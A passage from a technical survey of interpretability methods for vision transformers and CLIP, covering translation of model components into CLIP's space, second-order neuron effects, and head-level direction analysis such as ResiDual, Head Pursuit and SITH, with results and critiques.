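$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\left(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\right)\right] + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^{\top}f_i - I\rVert_F.$$

The first term is the average cosine distance from CLIP's vector $z_{\text{CLIP}}$. The second grows as the maps move away from pure rotations. Fixing the scale at 1 does not increase the first term, since cosine distance does not depend on length. In the two-head example, the penalty is smaller for 1 + 1 than for the other two solutions.

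A penalty is more realistic than a strict requirement. No map can preserve all lengths if CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than the model's own. Swin Base outputs 1,024 numbers, while the joint spaces of the Base and Large CLIP models have 512 and 768 dimensions, so some directions have to shrink or disappear. CLIP may also weight some features, such as printed letters, more heavily than DeiT does, and a rotation cannot correct for that.

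The theorem also doesn't rule out inconsistent translations across heads. DeiT's classifier uses only the sum of the contributions, so a direction has the same effect on its output whichever head produced it. A single shared map preserves this consistency, but separate rotations could translate the same direction into "dog" for one head and "boat" for another.

### How often the translated labels agree with DeiT's own

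DeiT's classifier has a vector for each ImageNet class in DeiT's own space, so Balasubramanian and colleagues could use it to check the translation. They first ran TextSpan on each component with these class vectors as the candidates, which gave ten class names per component without using CLIP. They then translated the contributions, ran TextSpan again with CLIP's vectors for the class names, and counted how many of the ten names were the same.

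| Method | Match rate | Cosine distance from CLIP's vector |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with the penalty (CompAlign) | 0.185 | 0.17 |

With CompAlign, fewer than two of the ten class names on a translated list also appear on DeiT's own list on average, so about four in five are absent. This is still better than the result with a single map. Two random lists of ten from 1,000 classes would share only 0.1 names, a match rate of 0.01, so the translation does carry over information about each component.

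Exact matching is a harsh test because ImageNet has many similar classes and TextSpan is greedy, so a small change in the first choice can alter the rest of the list. For one component chosen at random, DeiT's own list was nearly all about interiors, with names such as "wardrobe", "medicine cabinet" and "desk". CompAlign's list shared "bathtub", "dining table" and "shoji screen" with it. It also had "filing cabinet" and "bookstore", which fit the theme but count as misses. The other five were "snorkel", "bakery", "red wolf", "gyromitra" (a mushroom) and "Norwich terrier". Someone could probably still guess "interiors" from this list, but they would be much less sure.

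The 0.185 result is hard to judge without knowing how many names two lists share when both are made in DeiT's own space but from different photos. It would be a good result if they shared only three names in ten, but a poor one if they shared nine.

The cosine distances are less informative. Separate maps have many more parameters than one map, so they should fit better whether or not the translation is faithful. Any method can also lower its distance somewhat by predicting the large component that all CLIP image vectors share. A penalty can't improve the best possible fit to the training photos, so the small drop from 0.18 to 0.17 probably comes from the short training (at most one pass over ImageNet's validation photos) or less overfitting.

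DINO and DINOv2 are harder to check because self-supervised training doesn't produce a vector for each class. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tuned the training settings on DeiT and reused them for the other models. The labels for DINO and DINOv2 therefore depend on the assumption that the translation works about as well for them as for DeiT.

### Where the information is in each model

Some differences between the models show up without any translation. Balasubramanian and colleagues mean-ablated the layers' contributions one by one, starting from the last, and measured ImageNet accuracy. For CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy fell to zero once the last few layers were ablated. For DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, it fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were ablated. Ablating MaxViT's last four layers barely reduced its accuracy.

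Unlike CLIP and DINOv2, the last four models were all trained on ImageNet. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that training on ImageNet leads a model to store features useful for ImageNet classes across many layers. Class labels can't be the cause, since DINO was trained without them. But CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on far more images than the others, so the amount or variety of data could explain the difference just as well.

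This redundancy makes it risky to give each head one label. If twenty heads carry information about places, calling one of them "the place head" is misleading. Balasubramanian and colleagues instead score every pairing of a component with a feature, such as "pattern". They describe the feature with a few texts ("spotted pattern", "striped pattern" and so on), encode these with CLIP and make the resulting vectors perpendicular to each other. The score is

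$$s_{i,p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b\in B_p}\text{corr}\Bigl(\langle b,\, f_i(c_i)\rangle,\ \bigl\langle b,\, \textstyle\sum_j f_j(c_j)\bigr\rangle\Bigr),$$

where $B_p$ contains the $k$ vectors for feature $p$ and the correlation is over a set of photos. A component scores high on "pattern" if its output becomes more striped, in CLIP's terms, on the same photos where the model's whole vector does.

To check the scores, they measured how well each component alone could find photos that match a text, using CLIP's ranking of the photos as the standard. They then compared the order of the components on this test with their order by score, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones.

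| Model | Ranking components for a feature | Ranking features for a component |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.684 | 0.531 |
| DINO | 0.723 | 0.714 |
| DINOv2 | 0.703 | 0.716 |
| Swin | 0.801 | 0.628 |
| MaxViT | 0.849 | 0.681 |

The component rankings were most reliable for animals and locations. Correlations for location ranged from 0.82 in DeiT to 0.91 in Swin, while the correlation for shape in DINOv2 was only 0.51.

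These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because the two orderings aren't independent. Both use the same learned maps and text vectors, and CompAlign trained the translated total to resemble the CLIP vector used as the standard. The agreement shows that the score summarizes well what a translated component can retrieve, but it can't show that the translation was right.

The scores support the idea that features are spread widely. When Balasubramanian and colleagues ranked DeiT's components by their "location" score and used them to search for "forest" and "beach", a large share returned suitable photos, and the results got worse further down the ranking. In Swin and MaxViT, single components didn't respond strongly to any feature, but groups of them did. CompAlign could exaggerate this pattern, since it only checks the total and may assign part of one component's information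 to another. But the layer ablations, which don't involve CLIP, also point to redundancy in the models trained on ImageNet.

Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Lens*, found signs of redundancy inside DINOv2 as well. They trained the model while gradually removing heads until 24 were left, out of 72 in the small version and 144 in the base version. When they trained the base version to reproduce the original model's outputs, only 2 of the 24 remaining heads were the same in every run. Apparently, many different sets of heads can reproduce those outputs. This is compatible with DINOv2's rapid collapse in the layer ablations, because Książek and colleagues let the remaining heads adapt and Balasubramanian and colleagues didn't.

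### Whether the translation imports CLIP's concepts

CompAlign trains its maps to match CLIP, so the labels might describe how CLIP represents photos more than how DINO does. If DINO responds to something that CLIP does not, the translation will either omit it or label it as something that often occurs with it.

Balasubramanian and colleagues respond with an image search in the model's own representation space. For a feature such as "pattern", they choose the components whose score for it exceeds their scores for all other features by the widest margin. They add up these components' untranslated contributions for each photo and find the photos whose sums are most similar to the query photo's. CLIP helps choose the components but isn't used to compare the photos.

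For a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components returned leopards, and the "fabric" components returned other bags in similar glossy material. Each set of results resembled the original photo in the chosen respect but not overall. This separation would be unexpected if the scores were only an artefact of the translation.

This is the best evidence in the paper that components specialise, but it consists of selected examples that people judged by eye. The researchers also adjusted the number of components for each photo, usually to about three, or nine for Swin and MaxViT. A search with randomly chosen components would have been a useful comparison, since three random heads might also find photos with a nameable similarity.

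The digit results from Moayeri and colleagues also suggest that translation into CLIP's space doesn't give a model abilities it lacks. CLIP itself struggled with handwritten digits but was far better at them than the translated models. However, what the translation picks up depends on how one trains it. When they trained the map to match photos with ImageNet class names, it did about 5 percentage points better on tasks related to ImageNet and 11 points worse on unrelated ones.

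A correct description of a photo may still have little to do with the model's prediction. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) show a photo that a classifier labelled "cat" and Text-to-Concept described as "cushions". In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) moved a photo's vector slightly in the direction that makes its translation more similar to a text, and checked whether the score for the predicted class rose. With Text-to-Concept's top text, the score fell in 42% of cases for a supervised vision transformer and 49% for a small DINO. With random texts, it fell in 62% and 79%.

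Their own method reduced the rate to 1% and 4%, but it chooses texts by this same measure, so it was bound to do well. They make the same criticism of Balasubramanian and colleagues, whose method was not in the comparison, but the criticism only partly applies to that method. A component's label is a claim about what the component carries, and ablating the component can show whether the classifier uses that information. Balasubramanian and colleagues ablated components that scored high for location, and all six models they tested, including CLIP, then relied less on the backgrounds of bird photos.

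### What heads do that CLIP has no words for

Studies that don't use text also find specialised heads. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares DINOv2 with a supervised vision transformer on 5,000 ImageNet photos. It splits each token into a position part, which is the average for that place in the photo minus the overall average, and a content part, which is the remainder. It then measures how much each part influences where a head attends. In both models, some heads mainly matched content with content, others matched position with position, and others combined the two. DINOv2 combined content and position more than the supervised model did, and its middle layers kept more information about where each token was.

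This supports the idea that specialisation doesn't depend on CLIP, but it doesn't confirm any particular label. It also shows a limit of text labels. A head that links patches to their neighbours on the left may be important in DINOv2, but no sentence about a photo describes that function. RepDecompose takes the attention weights as given, so it leaves out this part of a head's function.

Książek and colleagues describe another group of DINOv2 heads that attend to a few isolated patches. They suspect that these "router" heads collect information and pass it on to other parts of the model. If so, much of the heads' effect is indirect, and a label based on their direct effect would leave that part out.

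DINOv2 has an advantage for heatmaps, which are meaningful only if tokens in late layers still describe their own patches. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that DINOv2's tokens usually match the content of their own patches, while a CLIP token could represent "cat" when the cat was elsewhere in the image. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) found that DINOv2's attention maps outlined objects better than those of CLIP and DeiT III, a later version of DeiT. RepDecompose's heatmaps have segmentation scores only for the other four models, not for DINOv2. On DeiT, the heatmaps classified 77% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73% for the method of Chefer and colleagues.

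### Giving DINOv2 a text encoder

Since late 2024, some researchers have trained a text encoder for the vision model itself instead of translating its representations into CLIP's image space. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains a new text encoder to match its vectors with captions. *DINOv3* (2025) does the same for DINOv2's successor. These encoders should reflect the model's own concepts better than CLIP's would, but they don't make decomposition easier. Both papers add two transformer layers between the frozen model and the text vectors. These layers are non-linear, so the contributions of DINOv2's attention heads no longer add up to the vector matched with text. Linear maps to CLIP and back therefore remain in use, for example in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026).

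*Talking to DINO* (2024) maps in the opposite direction, from CLIP's text vectors into DINOv2's space. During training, it picks the attention head that best matches each caption and compares the caption with the patches that this head highlights. DINOv2's vectors stay unchanged, so in principle one could compare words with a head's contribution without translating the contribution first. However, the method learns its map from patch vectors, so the map may not fit what the heads add to the class token. Moayeri and colleagues also tried mapping text into the other models' spaces, which worked less well than mapping the images into CLIP's.

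## Neurons described by their effect through later attention, 2024

The head-by-head method describes CLIP's attention heads but not its MLP neurons, which are far more numerous. ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models, has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues left out the neurons because the direct effects of the MLP blocks hardly vary between images, which gives TextSpan little to describe.

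Removing a neuron and recomputing the later layers also reveals little, because other neurons carry the same concept and the later layers may partly compensate for the removal, as McGrath and colleagues found in a language model.

In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues used an approach between these two. They calculated what each neuron adds to the image vector through the attention heads in later layers, and called this the neuron's second-order effect.

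### The route through later heads

Neuron $n$ in layer $l$ adds $p_i(I)\,w$ to token $i$ of image $I$, where $p_i(I)$ is its activation on that token and $w$ is its fixed vector. Heads in later layers carry part of this to the class token. As in the 2023 derivation, a head $h$ multiplies the token by an attention weight $a_i^h(I)$ and a matrix $W_{VO}^h$. This step is linear if the attention weights are taken as given, so the neuron's contribution can be computed separately from that of the rest of the token.

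Projecting the result into the joint space with $P$ and adding up all the later heads and all the tokens gives

$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{h} s_h(I)\, v_h, \qquad s_h(I) = \sum_i a_i^h(I)\,p_i(I), \qquad v_h = P\,W_{VO}^h\,w.$$

The first sum runs over every head in every layer after $l$. The number $s_h(I)$ depends on the image. It is the neuron's activation on each token, multiplied by the weight the head gives that token and summed over all tokens. The vector $v_h$ depends only on the model's weights, so computing it requires no images. Layer normalisation adds scaling factors and constants, which the team handled much as in 2023.

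With layers numbered from 0, the output of a neuron in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 passes through the attention heads of layers 10 and 11. Its second-order effect is therefore a mixture of 24 fixed vectors, one per head, and the image determines only their proportions. Neurons in layer 11 have no second-order effect because no attention layers follow them.

The invented example below has two later heads and two patches, and omits the class token. Head A gives the patches attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and head B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The neuron's fixed vectors are (3, 1) for head A and (1, 3) for head B.

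| Photo | Neuron's activation | Amount through head A | Amount through head B | Second-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 on the first patch | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | (5.0, 2.2) |
| 2 | 2 on the second patch | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | (3.0, 5.8) |

The neuron is equally active in both photos, but its effect points in different directions because different heads attend to the two patches. The formula doesn't guarantee that a neuron has one direction that words could describe. It would have one if its fixed vectors were nearly parallel, or if most of its effect always went through the same head.

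### Which neurons matter, and on which photos

Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the second-order effects of all the neurons in a layer at once, using averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, layers 9 to 11. This would fit with the neurons preparing information that the heads in those attention layers then move to the class token.

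Each neuron's effect is significant for less than 2% of images. When the team kept each neuron's effect only on the images where it was largest and replaced it with its average on the rest, accuracy hardly changed. When they ablated each neuron on just its 100 strongest images, accuracy dropped considerably. On a typical photo, only about 60 of a layer's 3,072 neurons add much specific to that photo.

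Each neuron's effects were also close to one-dimensional. For each neuron, the team took the images with the largest effects and computed the first principal component of those effects, the direction in which they vary most. They then replaced the neuron's effect on every image with its average effect plus a multiple of this direction. Replacing the effects of all neurons in a layer at once barely reduced accuracy.

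The table compares second-order effects with indirect effects. The team measured the indirect effects by replacing the neurons' activations with averages and letting the change carry through the later layers. Both rows are for layer 9.

| Effect | Accuracy after mean-ablation | Variance explained by the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

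The first component explains 48.2% of the variation, so more than half lies outside the chosen direction. "One direction per neuron" therefore describes what is sufficient for ImageNet classification better than it describes the effect itself. The accuracy test is also a lenient one, because it leaves the other layers untouched and errors from thousands of neurons can partly cancel out. Some of the advantage over indirect effects is expected from the setup, since a second-order effect in layer 9 is confined to roughly 24 dimensions, while an indirect effect can use all 512 dimensions of the joint space. Still, if the variation were spread evenly over 24 dimensions, the first component would explain only about 4%.

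Larger models show a similar but less pronounced pattern. In ViT-L/14, ablating any one layer lowered accuracy less, and the important neurons were spread over more layers.

### Why disabling the neurons does less damage

Accuracy falls to 29.6% when Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the neurons' second-order effects, but only to 52.3% when they disable the neurons. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the loss. The results fit that explanation but don't separate it from other causes, since disabling the neurons also affects the output through later MLPs and changes where the heads attend.

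The model scores 52.3% with the neurons disabled, so that figure shows how well it performs without them. The 29.6% figure shows how much of the intact model's performance depends on what passes through these routes. McGrath and colleagues raised the same issue for language models, asking whether the responsible part is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the ones that take over when it is gone.

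Researchers studying language models have more recently questioned whether other components take over at all when one is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that a few neurons in the final layer often accounted for most of that layer's compensation, while many others changed slightly. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a simpler mechanism in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The team changed the signal in these neurons step by step, from normal to reversed, and measured the contributions of 81 later directions.

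As the core neurons were weakened, the contributions changed roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switched on after a loss would contribute nothing new until the signal was weak enough, and then rise. For 68 of the 81 directions the slope was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the core neurons. These 52 already did so in the intact model, and their opposition weakened as the core neurons did. These proportions may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues picked directions linked to words for truth and falsehood.

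If CLIP contains similar components that counteract the neurons, the second-order ablation exaggerates how much the neurons matter, because it would remove their contribution and leave the counteracting components at full strength.

### A weighted list of texts for each neuron

Because a neuron's main direction $r_n^l$ is in the joint space, text vectors can approximate it:

$$r_n^l \approx \sum_{j} \gamma_j^{l,n}\, M_{\text{text}}(t_j), \qquad \text{with only } m \text{ of the weights } \gamma_j^{l,n} \text{ different from zero}.$$

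Gandelsman and colleagues chose the texts and weights with orthogonal matching pursuit, which, unlike SpLiCE, allows negative weights. They tried three text pools: the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, and about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes.

For example, the four top words for neuron 2914 in layer 9 are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". Its top texts from the pool of descriptions mention a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a celebrity endorsing a brand and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The photos on which the neuron has the largest effect show cars and boats. The team considers it polysemantic. One could also see a theme of wealth in most of the list, though no single text names it and the bullmastiff is hard to fit in.

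Other lists are more uniform. For neuron 4, the top words include "snowy" and "frost", and the top descriptions include falling snowflakes and people in extreme weather. But four texts never describe a neuron completely. When the team looked at the 50 strongest images for each neuron instead of the top 10, they began to see concepts the texts had missed.

The signs of the weights for neuron 974 are reversed between its two lists. In the list of descriptions, a photo taken during a race has a negative weight and a hammerhead shark has a positive one, while in the word list "races" is positive and "dolphin" is negative. This is probably because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the direction may have been flipped between the two runs. The signs can show that racing and sea animals are on opposite sides, but not which of them the neuron adds to the image vector.

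To test the lists, the team replaced every neuron's direction in layer 9 with its approximation from 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 texts. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy approached the original. With short lists, full descriptions worked better than single words, perhaps because one description can represent a direction that would take several single words. The gap closed as the lists grew.

The result at 128 texts is weak evidence that the texts describe the neurons correctly, because a sum of 128 vectors chosen from 30,000 can come fairly close to almost any direction in a 512-dimensional space. It would be useful to compare the texts with random vectors, as the 2023 study did. The short lists are a fairer test, and they are also short enough for people to read.

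### Splitting a neuron by head

If a neuron's concepts reach the output through different attention heads, separating the heads might separate the concepts. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* tries this on CLIP's convolutional image encoders, where the last neurons affect the image vector only through the heads of the single attention layer.

| Approximation | ImageNet accuracy |
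|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% |

Approximating each neuron's contribution with a single direction works noticeably less well here than in ViT-B/32. The test is stricter because the approximation replaces the entire image vector, not just one layer's share. Neuron-head pairs score perfectly by construction, because each pair has only one fixed vector, so its contribution always lies along one line.

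A neuron-head pair can be more specific than the neuron alone. One neuron's strongest images show butterflies, while the strongest images for its pairing with one of the heads show clothing with butterflies on it. The pairs still mix unrelated concepts, though less than the neurons do.

### Using the labels to find objects and predict mistakes

Gandelsman and colleagues used their neuron labels to separate objects from backgrounds. For a given class name, they selected the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose effect directions had the largest absolute dot products with the name's embedding. They averaged these neurons' activations on each patch, rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1, and marked every patch above 0.5 as part of the object.

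| Method, on ViT-B/32 | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order neurons | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |
| Patch heatmaps from 2023 | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |

The gain is small. In the examples shown, the neuron maps cover more of each object than the 2023 heatmaps do.

Predicting CLIP's mistakes is a more demanding test. If a neuron combines two unrelated concepts, an object of one kind should raise the score for the other. The team used the text lists to predict which unrelated objects would mislead CLIP, then generated images containing them. Across five pairs of classes, CLIP gave the predicted wrong answer for 5.3% to 22.7% of images, compared with at most 1.3% when the team used randomly chosen neurons.

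This is good evidence that the lists describe real effects, since they predicted errors on new images. Their advantage over other ways of choosing the objects varies. For the pair where second-order lists reached 22.7, lists based on indirect effects reached 6.3. For another pair, second-order lists reached 8.0 and taking the words closest to the wrong class gave 5.0, but results varied by several points between runs. Most of the generated images did not mislead CLIP.

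One reason may be that neurons interact. A neuron that would push an image towards the wrong class might stay inactive when another neuron is active, but the method treats each neuron separately. It also holds the attention weights fixed. A head computes these weights by comparing two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, computed from the tokens. A neuron that changes the queries or keys can redirect the head's attention to another part of the image, and the formula doesn't count this effect.

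The second-order effect also omits longer routes, such as those through a later MLP. Neurons in early layers have many such routes, so their small second-order effects don't show that they are unimportant.

### What activates a neuron and what it adds

CLIP-Dissect and MILAN label a neuron by the images that activate it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls such labels input-based, because they describe how the input determines the activation. Output-based labels, including the second-order ones, describe how the activation changes the output. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the two types equally important and argue that an ideal explanation would cover both.

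| | Activation-based label | Second-order label |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | Images that activate the neuron | What the neuron adds to the image vector through later heads |
| Usual form | One word or phrase | A weighted list of texts |
| Works on | Almost any vision model | CLIP's vision transformers |
| Leaves out | The neuron's effect on the output | Effects on attention and longer routes |

Tests of one kind of label don't settle the other. Even the image edits in *LINE* check only the activation-based kind.

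Gandelsman and colleagues didn't label the same neurons by activation for comparison, so it is hard to say how often the two kinds of label differ in CLIP. They did check that their texts matched the images with the largest second-order effects, which suggests that the two kinds often agree.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared two kinds of label for learned directions in language models: input labels, based on the texts that activate a direction, and output labels, based on the words it promotes. For 100 directions in Gemma 2, the two labels were similar in 41 cases. In 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label. In another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one direction was active in text about business competition and promoted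 words about war, as in "trade war". The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. Input labels were usually better for predicting what activated a direction, output labels were usually better for predicting its effect, and combinations worked best overall.

In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a map from a model's activations into CLIP's space to match the input images, the model's predicted classes, or both. For each ImageNet class, they removed the five neurons that matched it best. In a ResNet-50, accuracy on the class fell by 18.0 percentage points when the map was trained on predicted classes and by 12.6 when it was trained on input images, so training on predicted classes was better for finding neurons that the classifier relied on.

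The order reversed when Shi and colleagues tested a CLIP vision transformer on texture classes that were not part of the training. Removing the neurons selected with the input-trained map caused a 5.2-point drop, compared with 0.5 points for the output-trained map. A map trained on a model's ImageNet predictions may capture little about anything else. The second-order method avoids this problem because it calculates a neuron's effect from CLIP's own weights, though it still uses ImageNet photos to find the main direction.

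A single direction may also be too simple a summary of other units. Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that few of the features learned by sparse autoencoders had consistent one-dimensional effects later in the model. Even features with clear activation labels could have weak or unexpected effects. CLIP's neurons may be similar, since the first principal component explained only 11% of their indirect effects.

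## Directions inside an attention head, 2024 to 2026

A label such as "colour" for a whole attention head doesn't show which part of the head's output stands for green and which for red, or what else the head carries. A head in ViT-L/14 can write to the residual stream in 64 independent directions, and five texts from TextSpan describe them in little detail. Since 2024, researchers have tried to describe these directions separately. Some find the directions by running images through the model, and others calculate them from the model's weights.

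### How much one direction explains

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues began with TextSpan in their 2024 paper on ResiDual. TextSpan is a close variant of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP), the many-vector version of matching pursuit. After each pick, SOMP refits all its weights, while TextSpan removes the chosen text's direction from the head's outputs and from the other texts. Both leave the same remainder, which is the part of the outputs at right angles to every text chosen so far. Removing the chosen directions from the other texts therefore doesn't change their dot products with this remainder.

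TextSpan and SOMP use different rules to pick a text. TextSpan picks the text whose dot products with the head's outputs have the highest variance, which depends on their squares. SOMP, as Basile and colleagues later used it in *Head Pursuit*, picks the text whose dot products have the largest sum of absolute values. Suppose "snow" has dot products of 2, −2, 0 and 0 with a head's output on four photos, and "outdoors" has 1.2, −1.2, 1.2 and −1.2. The squares add up to 8 for "snow" and 5.76 for "outdoors", so TextSpan picks "snow". The absolute values add up to 4 and 4.8, so SOMP picks "outdoors". TextSpan therefore tends to favour texts with large dot products on a few images.

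The ResiDual team then asked how much of TextSpan's description comes from the single direction in which a head's output varies most. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a thesis that includes the ResiDual work, describes the test. For each head in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, the team ran TextSpan on the full outputs and orthogonal matching pursuit on the first principal component alone. Each algorithm picked five texts from the 3,498 sentences that Gandelsman and colleagues had used. The agreement score is

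$$Z = \frac{|\text{sim} - \mu|}{\sigma},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between the two sets of texts, $\mu$ is the average similarity between TextSpan's picks and the whole pool, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

The letters head (layer 22, head 8) scored almost 5, and its two lists were extremely similar. The lists for head 8 in layer 20 differed substantially but shared some broad themes. So the descriptions of some heads come almost entirely from the first component, while others come from several.

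A high score may also point to a limitation of the labels. The first component typically accounts for about a tenth of a late head's variance, so if it is enough to recover the head's five texts, those texts may describe little of the rest.

### Curved outputs

The team also estimated how many dimensions each head's outputs really have. They ran 80,000 ImageNet photos through five large vision transformers: two CLIP models, BLIP (another image-text model), DINOv2 and an ordinary supervised model. One estimate was the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance in a head's outputs. The other, TwoNN, uses the distances from each output to its two nearest neighbours and also works when the outputs lie on a curved surface.

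The true dimension of a head's output and the number of components PCA needs can differ a lot. For example, a head's output might move around a circle as an object's hue goes from red through yellow and blue back to red. A single number, the hue, determines the output, so its true dimension is one. But PCA needs two components because a circle doesn't fit on a straight line.

PCA's estimate rose steadily from the first layer to the last, while TwoNN's rose through the first half of the network and fell towards the end. Outputs are therefore nearly flat in early heads and more curved in late ones. This is a problem for any method that names straight directions, because they fit worst in the late layers, where the heads with the clearest labels are. On the circle, someone could correctly name one axis "red" and the other "yellow" and still miss that the head represents hue.

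### Directions that depend on the images

Principal components also depend on the images used to compute them. To measure how much, the ResiDual team compared each head's components on ImageNet with its components on 13 other datasets. Their measure repeatedly matches the two most similar components not yet matched, $u$ from one dataset and $v$ from the other. Each pair gets a value $s_r = \langle u, v\rangle\, w\, w'$, where $w$ and $w'$ are the strengths of the two components. The similarity is

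$$\text{sim} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_r s_r^2}{\sum_r (w_{1,r}\,w_{2,r})^2}},$$

where the bottom line pairs the strengths in descending order. The result is 1 if the directions are the same and have the same order of strength.

If a head uses the same two directions on both datasets, with strengths of 3 and 1 on the first and 1 and 3 on the second, the similarity is √(18/82) ≈ 0.47. A low score can therefore mean that the head uses the same directions in different proportions on the two datasets.

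Heads in the first layers had almost the same components on every dataset. In the last layers the similarity was lower, and a few heads stood out for each dataset. The colour head in layer 22 had very different components on ImageNet and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the same classes. The counting head in layer 23 stood out on two datasets of digits. Another head in that layer stood out on both digit datasets and on random noise, so it is probably less specific to digits. The order of the datasets by similarity was nearly the same in all five models, with an average correlation of 0.97.

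These results support the head labels, since the colour head changes when colour disappears. But they show that a description based on activations partly describes the dataset. Someone who studied this head using only sketches could easily miss most of what it does with colour.

### Weighting directions instead of heads

Before adjusting single directions, ResiDual tested whole heads by deleting everything else from the output of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 and measuring zero-shot accuracy.

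| What remains | Average accuracy on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Full model | 70% |
| All heads and nothing else | 62% |
| 5% of heads, chosen by correlation with the output | 71% |
| 5% of heads, chosen at random | 33% |
| All heads, each with a learned weight | 84% |

A well-chosen 5% of the heads, about 19, did as well as the full model on average. Accuracy rose from 54% to 74% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but fell from 74% to 70% on SUN397, a set of scenes. The learned weights did much better, but they need training on each task.

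ResiDual applies the same idea inside each head and MLP block. For a contribution $c$ with average $\mu$ and principal components $\phi_j$, it computes

$$\text{RD}(c) = \sum_j \lambda_j\,\langle c-\mu,\ \phi_j\rangle\,\phi_j$$

and learns the weights $\lambda_j$ for a task. Setting one weight to zero removes one direction and leaves the rest of the head's variation alone, so a user no longer has to keep or drop a head as a whole. The team computed the components on ImageNet and reused them for other tasks, assuming that ImageNet is varied enough to reveal the main directions.

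### Heads in models that generate text

*Head Pursuit* applies the approach to models that write text. These models already have a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) they can output, so they don't need CLIP's text encoder for labels. The vectors form the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final state into scores for the next token. Basile and colleagues use this matrix as the dictionary for SOMP.

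The logit lens, an older technique, compares an intermediate vector with the same matrix to find the tokens that score highest. This amounts to one step of matching pursuit on one example. SOMP adds steps and uses many examples together, so it can pick several tokens that account for different parts of a head's output. In the language model Mistral-7B, the top five tokens for one head were all months, and those for another were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English".

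The method can also find the heads related to a given concept. Basile and colleagues restrict the dictionary to relevant words, such as country names, and measure what share of each head's variance these words explain. Every head gets a score for each concept, so a head that carries two concepts can rank highly for both.

To test the rankings, they reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. With 8 of Mistral's 1,024 heads reversed, the model did noticeably worse on trivia questions whose answer was a country, while its performance on other questions declined more gradually. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads selected with the logit lens hurt performance on both kinds of question equally, so those heads were not specific to countries.

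A test on offensive language started from an incomplete word list. Reversing 32 heads cut toxic answers to 66% of their original number on one set of prompts and 49% on another, compared with 71% and 68% for the logit lens. With only 8 heads, the advantage was less consistent, and the logit lens did slightly better on the second set (81% against 83%).

The team also studied LLaVA-NeXT, which answers questions about images. Reversing 16 colour heads removed almost all colour words from its captions. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". A standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. Multiplying the outputs of 32 selected heads by five made colour words more than 60% more frequent. The heads selected for the two datasets of digits overlapped, and reversing them also hurt recognition of traffic signs,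 many of which contain numbers.

These experiments test the labels more directly than a reconstruction does, because the labelled concept appears in or disappears from the text the model generates. They are less informative about how much the unedited model relies on each head, because reversing a head's output changes it by twice as much as deleting it would, and the change also passes through all the later layers.

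### Directions calculated from the weights

ResiDual and *Head Pursuit* both need a dataset. In March 2026, *From Weights to Concepts*, by Francesco Gentile and colleagues, introduced SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), a method that finds directions without one.

SITH uses the matrix $W_{VO}$, which determines what a head writes for each token it attends to. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts. For a token $x$,

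$$x\,W_{VO} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,\langle x, u_i\rangle\, v_i.$$

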